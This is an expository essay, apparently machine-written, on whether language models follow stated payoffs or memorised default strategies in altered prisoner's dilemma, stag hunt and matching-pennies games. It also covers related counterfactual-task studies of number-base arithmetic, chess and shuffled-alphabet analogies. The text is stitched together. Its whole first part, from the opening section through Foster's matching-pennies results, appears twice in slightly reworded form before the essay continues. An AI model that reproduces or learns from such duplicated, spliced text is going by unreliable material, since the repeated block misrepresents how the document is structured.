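# Changing the payoffs of familiar games to test whether AI models follow incentives or default strategies

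## Payoffs, familiar games and the question being tested

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Economists and psychologists have used the game since the 1950s to study when people work together. In the last few years, researchers have begun giving it to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

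In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet play each other for 16 rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each copy 4 points a round, while defecting on a cooperator earned the defector 6. Both copies cooperated every time and finished with 64 points each. The researchers then swapped these two payoffs but kept the names of the actions. Each copy finished with 96 points, which was possible only if both cooperated in every round again.

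The second result has two possible explanations. The model may have considered the new payoffs and concluded that cooperation was the best choice, or it may cooperate in any game that looks like a prisoner's dilemma, regardless of the payoffs. Both explanations predict 96 points. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to change the game so that they predict different moves, and finding such a change takes a little game theory.

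### How a game reaches a language model

A payoff matrix is a table of what each player receives for every combination of actions. A language model works on text, so the experimenter writes the table out in sentences. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) used a three-part prompt that later studies have copied: the rules, then the history of play, then a question asking for the next move. Once both players have answered, a program looks up their payoffs, adds the round to the history, which is the model's only record of the match, and sends out the longer text.

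Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models this version of the prisoner's dilemma. If both players pick J, each gets 3 points. If both pick F, each gets 1. If one picks J and the other picks F, the player who picked J gets nothing and the other gets 5. The letters stand for "cooperate" and "defect" and are chosen at random for each match. Akata and colleagues had introduced neutral letters so that the names of the actions would not influence the choice.

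Prompts differ in whether they include an instruction to maximise earnings, which will matter later. Georgousis and colleagues told the model to maximise points. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, only listed what each player would earn.

### Best replies and equilibria

Four letters denote the payoffs in any symmetric game with two actions, where both players face the same choices and rewards. T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The table gives Affonso's numbers for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag counts as cooperating, and hunting a hare counts as defecting.

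| Your action | The other player's action | Your payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Your payoff, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | T = 5 | T = 3 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R = 3 | R = 4 |
| Defect | Defect | P = 1 | P = 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S = 0 | S = 0 |

A best reply is the action that gives a player the most points given what the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply both to a cooperator (5 points instead of 3) and to a defector (1 point instead of 0). An action that is the best reply to everything the other player can do is called dominant, and a player who has one doesn't need to guess what the other will do. Defecting is dominant in any game where T > R > P > S. The dilemma arises because R is larger than P, so if both players defect, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

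The stag hunt swaps the top two payoffs, so that R > T > P > S (some definitions let T and P be equal). The best reply to a cooperator is now to cooperate, which earns 4 instead of 3, while the best reply to a defector is still to defect, so neither action dominates. The only reason to defect, by hunting a hare instead of the stag, is the fear that the partner will do the same. The players face a coordination problem, and each needs some idea of what the other will do.

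A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both players defect. The stag hunt has two in which neither player randomizes: both hunt the stag, or both catch hares.

Some games have no equilibrium of that kind. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If a player is certain to show a particular side, the opponent can exploit that. In equilibrium, each player uses a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities, in this case one half each.

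All of this describes one-shot play, where the players meet only once. In repeated play, a choice can also affect what the partner does next. For example, a tit-for-tat partner cooperates first, then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma against this partner, defecting throughout earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Cooperating throughout earns 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32, because the partner has no later round in which to retaliate.

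That last figure is the starting point for an argument that game theorists call backward induction. If both players know which round is the last, both will defect in it. Nothing done in round nine can then change round ten, so both defect in round nine as well, and so on back to the first. The argument needs a known final round, but the game description that Georgousis and colleagues print doesn't give the number of rounds, so the 64 points in the first half of their pair don't prove a mistake. A player trying to maximize points could reasonably have earned them with a partner who returns cooperation.

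Affonso's prompts state the number of rounds, and models respond to this information very differently. In the ten-round cooperation games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1 per cent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 55.6 to 56.9 per cent between the same rounds. Gemini's drop is clearly a response to something in the rules. It is harder to say whether Gemini was responding to the payoffs, because defecting in the last round is also the standard textbook advice.

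### Why memory is a live explanation

Language models are trained on very large collections of text, where these games appear often in textbooks, lecture notes, encyclopedias and popular science, usually with the answer. The same payoff numbers also recur. Affonso describes 5, 3, 1, 0 as the standard matrix of experimental economics, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) used the same four numbers in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*.

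Leaving out a game's name is probably not enough to keep a model from recognising it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) takes this precaution, using prompts that mention neither the game's name nor any prison. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) took the rules of an earlier experiment, in which two players earn 100 points for picking the same action and lose 50 for picking different ones. They showed the rules, with neutral action names, to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and where play would end up. Most of the models identified a coordination game and gave the right move, but they did less well on the third question. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that one cannot tell from watching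 such models play whether a convention formed during the game or the models reproduced it from the research literature.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), whose study Barrie and Törnberg had criticised, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They pointed out that recognising a game does not prove that a model ignores what the prompt literally says. This is correct, and it limits what Barrie and Törnberg's questions can establish. But they also conceded that the point is hard to test conclusively. A footnote describes informal trials with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts or rejects it. Most models said they had based their choices on the existing literature, but a model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence either way.

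*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of tournaments in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, grants that the models know a great deal about the research on that game but argues that they also reason. It offers three grounds: many of the situations were new, the models had distinct styles, and their written explanations tracked what opponents were doing. The second ground is weak evidence of reasoning, because two models with different fixed habits would also have distinct styles. The first is better, but facing a new opponent doesn't change the incentives, and a memorised rule such as tit-for-tat can work well against new opponents.

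Particular words, rather than a remembered game, can also trigger a model's default strategy. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that three open models, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, cooperated in every round of a 50-round prisoner's dilemma when asked for a bare answer, even though the prompt named mutual defection as the equilibrium. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs made no difference, but replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels ended the pattern. When Llama-3-70B could work through the problem step by step before answering, it defected in almost every round.

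The training text also points in more than one direction. The textbook answer to the one-shot game is to defect, while the popular moral of the repeated game is that cooperators prosper. Over ten cooperation games, the cooperation rates of Affonso's 25 models ranged from 1.5 per cent (OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6). A low rate doesn't prove that a model is calculating, because always defecting can be a habit just as cooperating can. A model that defects out of habit will look as if it follows incentives until the payoffs change and defecting is no longer the best move.

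### Two claims and three ways to change a game

A default strategy is behaviour that a model shows in a familiar game whatever the stated payoffs are. The term applies whether the behaviour comes from textbooks, later training that rewards agreeable answers, or something else. Researchers can test for a default strategy by changing only the payoffs and checking whether the model's choices stay the same.

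Payoff-following means choosing actions that change with the stated payoffs in the direction that a specified goal and belief predict. The goal and belief must be specified because "the model follows incentives" yields no prediction without them. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, a player who reads every number correctly will still cooperate, whatever the other player does, if its goal is the largest combined score. In Affonso's stag hunt, the choice can depend on what the player believes its partner will do. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the average payoff is 4p for cooperating and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p for defecting, so cooperating has the higher average payoff only when p is above two thirds. Two players with the same goal and the same matrix can therefore choose differently and both be following the payoffs. An experimenter who picks the goal and belief after seeing the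 results can make almost any behaviour count as payoff-following, so both have to be fixed beforehand.

In the opening pair, a player who wants points and treats every round as a one-shot game should defect under the first set of numbers, so that version of payoff-following is ruled out. A player who wants points and expects the other player to return cooperation should cooperate under both sets. A model with a cooperative default would do the same, so the pair cannot distinguish between the two.

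Experimenters can alter a game in three ways. A payoff change alters the numbers but keeps the action names, while a label change does the reverse. A neutral change, such as multiplying all payoffs by ten, should not affect behaviour under standard theory. Neutral changes serve as a check on payoff changes, since a model might react to seeing different numbers without reacting to what they imply. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five commercial models shift their cooperation rates when every payoff is multiplied by the same constant.

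Foster's experiment combines all three changes in a lopsided version of matching pennies. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, and the column player chooses Left or Right. In units of a base prize, Row earns k for Top against Left, 2 for Bottom against Right, and 1 otherwise. Column earns 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match. Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8 (the payoff change), rotated the letters that named the actions (the label change), and set the base prize at $10, $100 and $1,000 (the neutral change).

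In equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other's two actions have equal expected payoffs. Column's payoffs don't depend on k, so Row should play Top half the time whatever k is. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row's expected payoff is qk + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/k, so raising Row's prize should make Column play Left less often without changing how often Row plays Top.

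When allowed to reason before answering, all six models that Foster tested chose Top more often as Row when their own prize grew. At k = 8 they chose it in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, compared with 96 percent for human players in the original version of the game. By contrast, raising the base prize tenfold changed no model's average by more than 4.4 percentage points. At k = 2, all six models playing as Row picked whichever action the prompt listed first in nearly every reply.

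## Payoffs, familiar games and the question being tested

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Economists and psychologists have used the game since the 1950s to study when people cooperate. Researchers have recently begun giving it to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

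Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet play each other for 16 rounds. Both cooperated every time, so each earned 4 points a round and finished with 64. The researchers then kept the names of the actions but raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 6 and lowered the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 6 to 4. Each copy finished with 96 points, which was possible only if both cooperated in every round again.

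The second result could have two explanations. The model may have considered the new payoffs and worked out that cooperating was the best choice, or it may cooperate in any game that looks like a prisoner's dilemma, regardless of the payoffs. Both explanations predict 96 points. To distinguish them, an experimenter needs to find a change that makes them predict different moves, which takes a little game theory.

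### How a game reaches a language model

A payoff matrix is a table of what each player receives for every combination of actions. A language model works on text, so the experimenter writes the table out in sentences. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) built each prompt from the rules, the history of play so far and a question asking for the next move, in that order. Once both players have answered, a program looks up their payoffs, adds the round to the history, which is the model's only record of the match, and sends the updated prompt.

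*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used the same form to test 25 models. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both pick J and 1 point if both pick F. If only one picks J, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. The letters stand for "cooperate" and "defect", and a random draw decides which letters each match uses. Akata and colleagues had used neutral letters so that the names of the actions would not influence the choice.

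Georgousis and colleagues told models in the prompt to maximise points, whereas Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, listed what each player would earn without telling models to earn as much as possible. This difference matters for interpreting the results.

### Best replies and equilibria

Four letters denote the payoffs in any symmetric two-action game, where both players face the same choices and rewards. T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) the payoff for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) the payoff for mutual defection, and S (sucker's payoff) the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The table gives Affonso's numbers for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag counts as cooperating, and hunting a hare counts as defecting.

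| Your action | The other player's action | Your payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Your payoff, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | T = 5 | T = 3 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R = 3 | R = 4 |
| Defect | Defect | P = 1 | P = 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S = 0 | S = 0 |

A best reply is the action with the highest payoff for a player, given what the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best reply. It earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 point instead of 0 against a defector. An action that is the best reply to everything the other player can do is called a dominant action, and a player who has one does not need to guess what the other will do. Defecting is dominant in any game with the ordering T > R > P > S. The dilemma arises because R is larger than P, so two players who each take their dominant action get 1 point apiece when they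 could have had 3.

The stag hunt swaps the top two payoffs, so that R > T > P > S (some definitions let T and P be equal). The best reply to a cooperator is now to cooperate, which earns 4 instead of 3, while the best reply to a defector is still to defect, so neither action dominates. The only reason to hunt hare (defect) rather than stag (cooperate) is the fear that the partner will hunt hare too. The players face a coordination problem, in which each needs to predict what the other will do.

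A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both players defect. The stag hunt has two in which neither player randomizes, one where both hunt the stag and one where both catch hares.

Some games have no equilibrium of that kind. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If either player is certain to show a particular side, the opponent can exploit that. In equilibrium, each player uses a mixed strategy, choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities, which here are one half each.

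All of this describes one-shot play, a single round between players who will not meet again. In repeated play, a choice can also affect what the partner does next. One example is ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in the table against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. Defecting throughout earns 14 points in total, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Cooperating throughout earns 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32, because the partner has no later round in which to retaliate.

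That last figure matters because of an argument that game theorists call backward induction. If both players know which round is the last, both will defect in it. Nothing done in round nine can then change round ten, so both defect in round nine as well, and so on back to the first. The argument requires a known final round, but the game description that Georgousis and colleagues print doesn't state the number of rounds, so the 64 points in the first half of their pair do not prove that the player made a mistake. A player trying to score points could reasonably have earned them with a partner who returns cooperation.

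Affonso's prompts state the number of rounds, and models respond to this very differently. In the ten-round cooperation games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1 per cent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 55.6 to 56.9 per cent. Gemini's drop is clearly a response to something in the rules, but it is harder to say whether it is a response to the payoffs, because "defect in the last round" is also the standard textbook advice.

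### Why memory is a live explanation

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including many textbooks, lecture notes, encyclopedias and popular science pieces that describe these games, usually along with the answer. The same payoffs recur too. Affonso describes 5, 3, 1, 0 as the standard matrix of experimental economics, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) used the same four numbers in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*.

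Leaving out a game's name probably does not fully prevent a model from recognising it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompts that take this precaution and also avoid any mention of prison. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) tested whether models could recognise a game from its rules alone. They used the rules of an earlier experiment, in which two players earn 100 points for picking the same action and lose 50 for picking different ones. They showed these rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and where play would end up. Most of the models identified a coordination game and gave the right move, but they did less well at predicting where play would end up. Barrie and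 Törnberg concluded that an observer cannot tell from such models' play whether a convention formed during the game or was reproduced from the research literature.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the study that the critics had questioned, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that recognising a game does not prove that a model ignores what the prompt literally says. That is correct, and it limits what the critics' questions can establish. But the researchers also concede that the point is hard to test conclusively. They add in a footnote that in informal trials with the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts or rejects it, most models said that they had based their choices on the existing literature, although what a model says about its own reasons is weak evidence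 either way.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of tournaments in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, argues directly that the models reason, while granting that they know a great deal about the research on that game. It offers three grounds: many of the situations were new, the models had distinct styles, and their written explanations tracked what opponents were doing. The distinct styles are weak evidence, since two models with different fixed habits would also have them. Novelty is a better argument, but facing a new opponent doesn't change the incentives, and a memorised rule such as tit-for-tat copes well with new opponents.

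A default strategy can also depend on particular words in the prompt. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that three open models, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, cooperated in every round of a 50-round prisoner's dilemma when told to give only their answer, even though the prompt named mutual defection as the equilibrium. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs made no difference, but replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels ended the pattern. Llama-3-70B also defected in almost every round when it reasoned step by step before answering.

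The training text also contains different lessons about how to play. The textbook answer to the one-shot game is to defect, while the popular moral of the repeated game is that cooperators prosper. Over ten cooperation games, the 25 models Affonso tested cooperated anywhere from 1.5 per cent of the time (OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6). Either rate could reflect habit rather than calculation. A model that always defects out of habit will look like a flawless game theorist until someone changes the payoffs.

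### Two claims and three ways to change a game

A default strategy is behaviour that a model shows in a familiar game whatever the stated payoffs are. The definition applies whether the behaviour comes from textbooks or from later training that rewards agreeable answers. Researchers can test for a default strategy by changing only the payoffs. If the model is following one, its choices will stay the same.

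Payoff-following means choosing actions that change with the stated payoffs in the direction that a specified goal and belief predict. Without a specified goal and belief, the claim that a model follows incentives doesn't predict any particular action. In the prisoner's dilemma in the table, a player who reads every number correctly but wants the largest combined score cooperates whatever the other player does. In the stag hunt in the table, the choice also depends on what the player believes the partner will do. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an average payoff of 4p and defecting has an average payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so cooperating has the higher average only when p is above two thirds. Two players with the same goal and the same matrix can therefore choose differently and both be following the payoffs. Experimenters have to specify the goal and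 belief before seeing the results, because choosing them afterwards can make almost any behaviour count as payoff-following.

Claude's results of 64 and 96 points don't fit a player who wants points and treats every round as a one-shot game, because that player should defect under the original numbers. The results can't distinguish a player who wants points and expects its partner to return cooperation from a model with a cooperative default, because each would cooperate under both sets of numbers.

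Experimenters can alter a game in three ways. A payoff change alters the numbers but keeps the action names, and a label change does the reverse. A neutral change, such as multiplying all payoffs by ten, should not affect behaviour according to standard theory. Neutral changes are a check on payoff changes, because a model might react to different numbers without reacting to what they imply. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five commercial models shift their cooperation rates when experimenters multiply every payoff by the same constant.

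Foster's experiment combines all three changes. It uses a lopsided version of matching pennies, in which the row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player chooses Left or Right. Payoffs are multiples of a base prize. Row earns k for Top against Left, 2 for Bottom against Right, and 1 otherwise. Column earns 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match. Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8 (the payoff change), rotated the letters that named the actions (the label change), and set the base prize at $10, $100 and $1,000 (the neutral change).

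In equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other's two actions have equal expected payoffs. Column's payoffs never change, so Row should play Top half the time at every k. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row's expected payoff is qk + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/k. Raising Row's prize, k, should therefore make Column play Left less often without changing how often Row plays Top.

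It had a large effect on Row. When they reasoned before answering, all six models moved towards Top as their own prize grew, and at k = 8 they chose it in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. Human players in the original version of the game chose Top 96 per cent of the time. But raising the base prize tenfold changed no model's average by more than 4.4 percentage points. At k = 2, when playing Row, all six models nearly always picked the action the prompt listed first.

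This is a failure by the standard of the equilibrium, and an odd one, because every reply that Foster sampled from Google's Gemma 4 worked out the equilibrium mix correctly before settling on a single action. But it looks like competent payoff-following if Row wants money and thinks Column is equally likely to go Left or Right. Top is then worth (k + 1)/2 and Bottom 3/2, so the two tie at k = 2 and Top is clearly better at k = 4 and k = 8. A much cruder rule, "pick the row with the biggest prize in it", gives the same results, so these choices alone cannot show whether the models were following that rule or comparing expected payoffs.

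## Altered versions of familiar tasks before games

Researchers altered other familiar tasks to check for memorised answers before they applied the method to games. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 11 tasks they were known for, including addition, programming, chess and guitar chords, under both the usual conditions and altered ones. A model that has learned how addition works should add about as well in base 9 as in base 10, while one that has mostly learned base-10 sums should do much worse in base 9.

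### A task, an input and a world

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f_w(x) that gives an answer for an input x in a "world" w. The world is the set of conditions assumed in a question, such as the number base in arithmetic or the starting position in chess. The default world is the one assumed in most written examples of the task, and any other world is counterfactual. Some counterfactual worlds are in common use, such as base 16 in programming. A game with altered payoffs fits the same scheme, with the payoff matrix as part of the world.

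The experimenter describes the task, the input and the world in a prompt, then compares the model's answer with the correct one, f_w(x). If the problems are equally hard in the default and counterfactual worlds, the difference in accuracy between them shows how much of the model's skill works only under default conditions. Most of the later argument is about whether the problems are equally hard.

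In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine, so 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. The table gives results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as percentages. For the sums, the prompt included an instruction to think step by step.

| Number base | Naming the next number | Two-digit sums | Four-digit sums | Two-digit sums after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 60.2 | 24.0 | 99.9 |
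| 9 | 90.0 | 38.6 | 14.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 83.4 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 56.5 | 8.9 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 9.1 | 88.7 |

In the chess task, the model had to say whether a four-move opening was legal. The altered version swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and kept every other rule the same. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8 per cent to 53.6 per cent, when random guessing would score 50 per cent.

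### The comprehension check

A model could fail at base-9 arithmetic because it missed or misread the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer differs between the original and altered versions of the task. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next (in base 9, 20 follows 18). For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start.

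GPT-4 passed the chess check every time and the base-9 check nine times in ten, so misreading the instructions explains little of its drop in accuracy on the altered tasks. Google's PaLM-2 scored only 53.5 per cent on the base-9 check, which makes its near-zero score on base-9 sums harder to interpret, because it may have misread the instructions.

The check has limits, some of which Wu and colleagues point out. One of their tasks uses ThonPy, an invented version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. The check asks for results such as the fourth item of "qrstu", which is itself a small programming problem, so a model that programs poorly could score low even if it understood the new rule. A high score shows only that a model can state the rule when asked about it directly, which is easier than following it through a longer calculation.

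A model can also give the right answer on an altered task without following the alteration. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) gave models sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" and measured whether they then expected families to feed cats cabbages or fish. Several models preferred cabbages, the right answer in the altered world. The researchers then began the next sentence with "In reality", which makes fish the right answer again. GPT-3 preferred answers like cabbages on 71.3 per cent of items before this change and 28.0 per cent after it, while GPT-2 went only from 53.7 to 51.9 per cent. GPT-2 seems to have been reacting to words like "vegetarians" and not to the hypothetical.

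### Reasoning and reciting together

Wu and colleagues concluded that models can both reason and recite, to varying degrees. The models beat chance on the altered versions of most tasks, and those that did well on the default versions usually did well on the altered ones, so some of the skill carried over. But scores were much lower on the altered versions than on the default ones, and models did better when the alteration was more common. Among altered guitar tunings, for instance, GPT-4 did best on one that many guitarists use.

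They also point to the four-digit sums. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. They read this as a sign of memorisation, since length should matter little to a model that is recalling answers. This is the weakest part of their case, because a slow decline is also what one would expect from a well-practised procedure, with or without memorised sums. A model that works through every sum and gets each column right 99 per cent of the time will solve about 98 per cent of two-digit sums and 96 per cent of four-digit ones. A model that gets each column right 62 per cent of the time will go from 38 per cent to 15, which is close to what GPT-4 did in base 9.

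The last column of the table shows that sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's score in base 9 from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. The model still did worse than in base 10, but it could learn most of what it lacked from the examples.

### The altered alphabets

Researchers publicly disputed the question of equal difficulty in the case of letter-string analogies. In a typical puzzle, a b c d turns into a b c e, and the solver has to work out what i j k l should turn into. Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle, and the three researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

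In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that the puzzles, or similar ones, might be in the training text. They shuffled the alphabet, so that it began x y l k w b f z t n, printed the new order in the prompt, and made some steps two letters long instead of one. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10 per cent on four of the six puzzle types. It still did well only on removing a repeated letter and sorting, which never require the solver to supply a new letter. The 121 students who took the same test scored high throughout. Hodel and West had shown the puzzles beforehand to Webb, who had expected people to find them much harder too.

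*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reports a more systematic version. Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested three GPT models and 263 people. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 per cent right and GPT-4 got 45 per cent. People did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger. On harder puzzles, people and models both did badly, and this contrast was weaker.

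Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a shuffled alphabet makes the solver count positions in a list, which language models of that period did poorly and which has no bearing on analogy. In one puzzle, b f z t turns into b f z n, and the solver must change p d i c in the same way. Models have learned the order of the ordinary alphabet from long exposure, but with the shuffled one they have to identify t and n as neighbours and then find the letter after c, which is s.

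To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run computer code. Without being prompted, it wrote programs that looked up each letter's position, so that b f z t became 6, 7, 8, 9. Its accuracy rose to roughly the human level. When they told the same system not to run code, its accuracy was 22.5 per cent, close to ordinary GPT-4's 21.7, so the gain came from the code rather than another feature of that system. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step helped less. When they asked it how far apart two letters stood in the new alphabet, it was right 10.8 per cent of the time.

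Lewis and Mitchell, answering a preprint of this reply, denied that the puzzles require counting. They argued that a solver only needs to see which letter comes next, and that GPT-4 could do this. In their comprehension check, it named the next letter correctly every time, even where letters had moved. This is a fair point, but it doesn't settle how to interpret the 10.8 per cent. Naming the letter after t only requires reading it off a printed list. Solving the puzzle also requires noticing, unprompted, that t and n are neighbours, which the check doesn't test.

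The code result doesn't show that GPT-4 could reason inside the new alphabet, because turning letters into positions converts the alphabet back into ordinary numbers, which GPT-4 knew extremely well. Webb and colleagues respond that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 chose the translation itself. According to the error counts in the 2024 version of their paper, the code-running model solved only 70 of 120 puzzles and failed all 20 that asked it to repair a broken sequence. In 16 of those 20 failures, it applied a different rule that also fitted the example.

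On balance, the reply rebuts the broadest form of the criticism by showing that GPT-4's failures on problems with shuffled alphabets are poor evidence that it could not draw analogies. It does not show that familiarity played no part in the original successes.

Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments is harder to explain by counting. The puzzle is a three-by-three grid of digits that follow a rule, with one cell blank. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had always left the bottom-right cell blank. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 47.7 per cent, although it correctly located the blank in all nine cases, while people's accuracy rose from 71.5 to 77.1 per cent. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected either. However, a model that writes text from left to right may have had an advantage in the original version, where the answer is the next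 item on the page. Moving the blank removes that advantage, which people did not depend on.

### Added difficulty and habit

A model may score lower on an altered task because it falls back on a memorised habit or because the alteration makes the task harder. Suppose a model adds in base 8 by converting both numbers to base 10, adding them, and converting the result back. That takes four operations, where adding in base 10 takes one. If the model gets each operation right 90 per cent of the time, it will score 90 per cent in base 10 and about 66 per cent in base 8, even if it never falls back on a memorised habit.

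Wu and colleagues acknowledged this problem, using the example of a task that asks for a given note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. A model might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, as musicians often do, which takes two steps instead of one. They added that needing the extra step may itself be a sign that the model depends on the usual key. That seems right, but this dependence is a milder fault than ignoring the instruction.

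Hodel and West, and also Lewis and Mitchell, tested people on the same problems. This can show whether an alteration is hard for everyone, but it can't rule out difficulties specific to language models, such as counting. Wrong answers are often more informative. A model that answers 61 to 25 + 36 in base 9 has given the base-10 answer, which points to habit, whereas 53 looks like a slip. Wu and colleagues saw both patterns when they asked GPT-4 to write code for drawings turned upside down or on their side. It left some houses and penguins upright, but it struggled to produce recognisable cakes and unicorns. A game with two actions has only one wrong move, so that move could come from either habit or confusion.

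### Which step fails

To locate the failure, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, split the work into four stages. The model identifies the relevant variables, draws a graph of which ones affect which, says what the altered question has changed, and then works out the consequences. At each stage the researchers supplied the correct answers to the earlier stages, so that mistakes in those stages could not cause errors in later ones. They ran seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 11 existing datasets, one of which was the number-base arithmetic from Wu and colleagues.

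The 2025 preprint of *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* applies the scheme to 14 + 57. The number base changes, the two numbers stay fixed, and the calculation connects them to the answer, which is 71 in base 10 and 73 in base 8. The preprint describes the altered calculation as converting the numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the sum back, so even the reference solution is longer than the original.

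The models were good at drawing the graph and spotting what had changed. They were worse at identifying the variables, especially unstated intermediate steps, and at working out the consequences. In the final stage, on the number-base problems, GPT-5 scored 82.7 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 52.4 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and wrong items. These results support the suspicion that a model can pass a comprehension check by recognising the new condition and still fail to work out its consequences.

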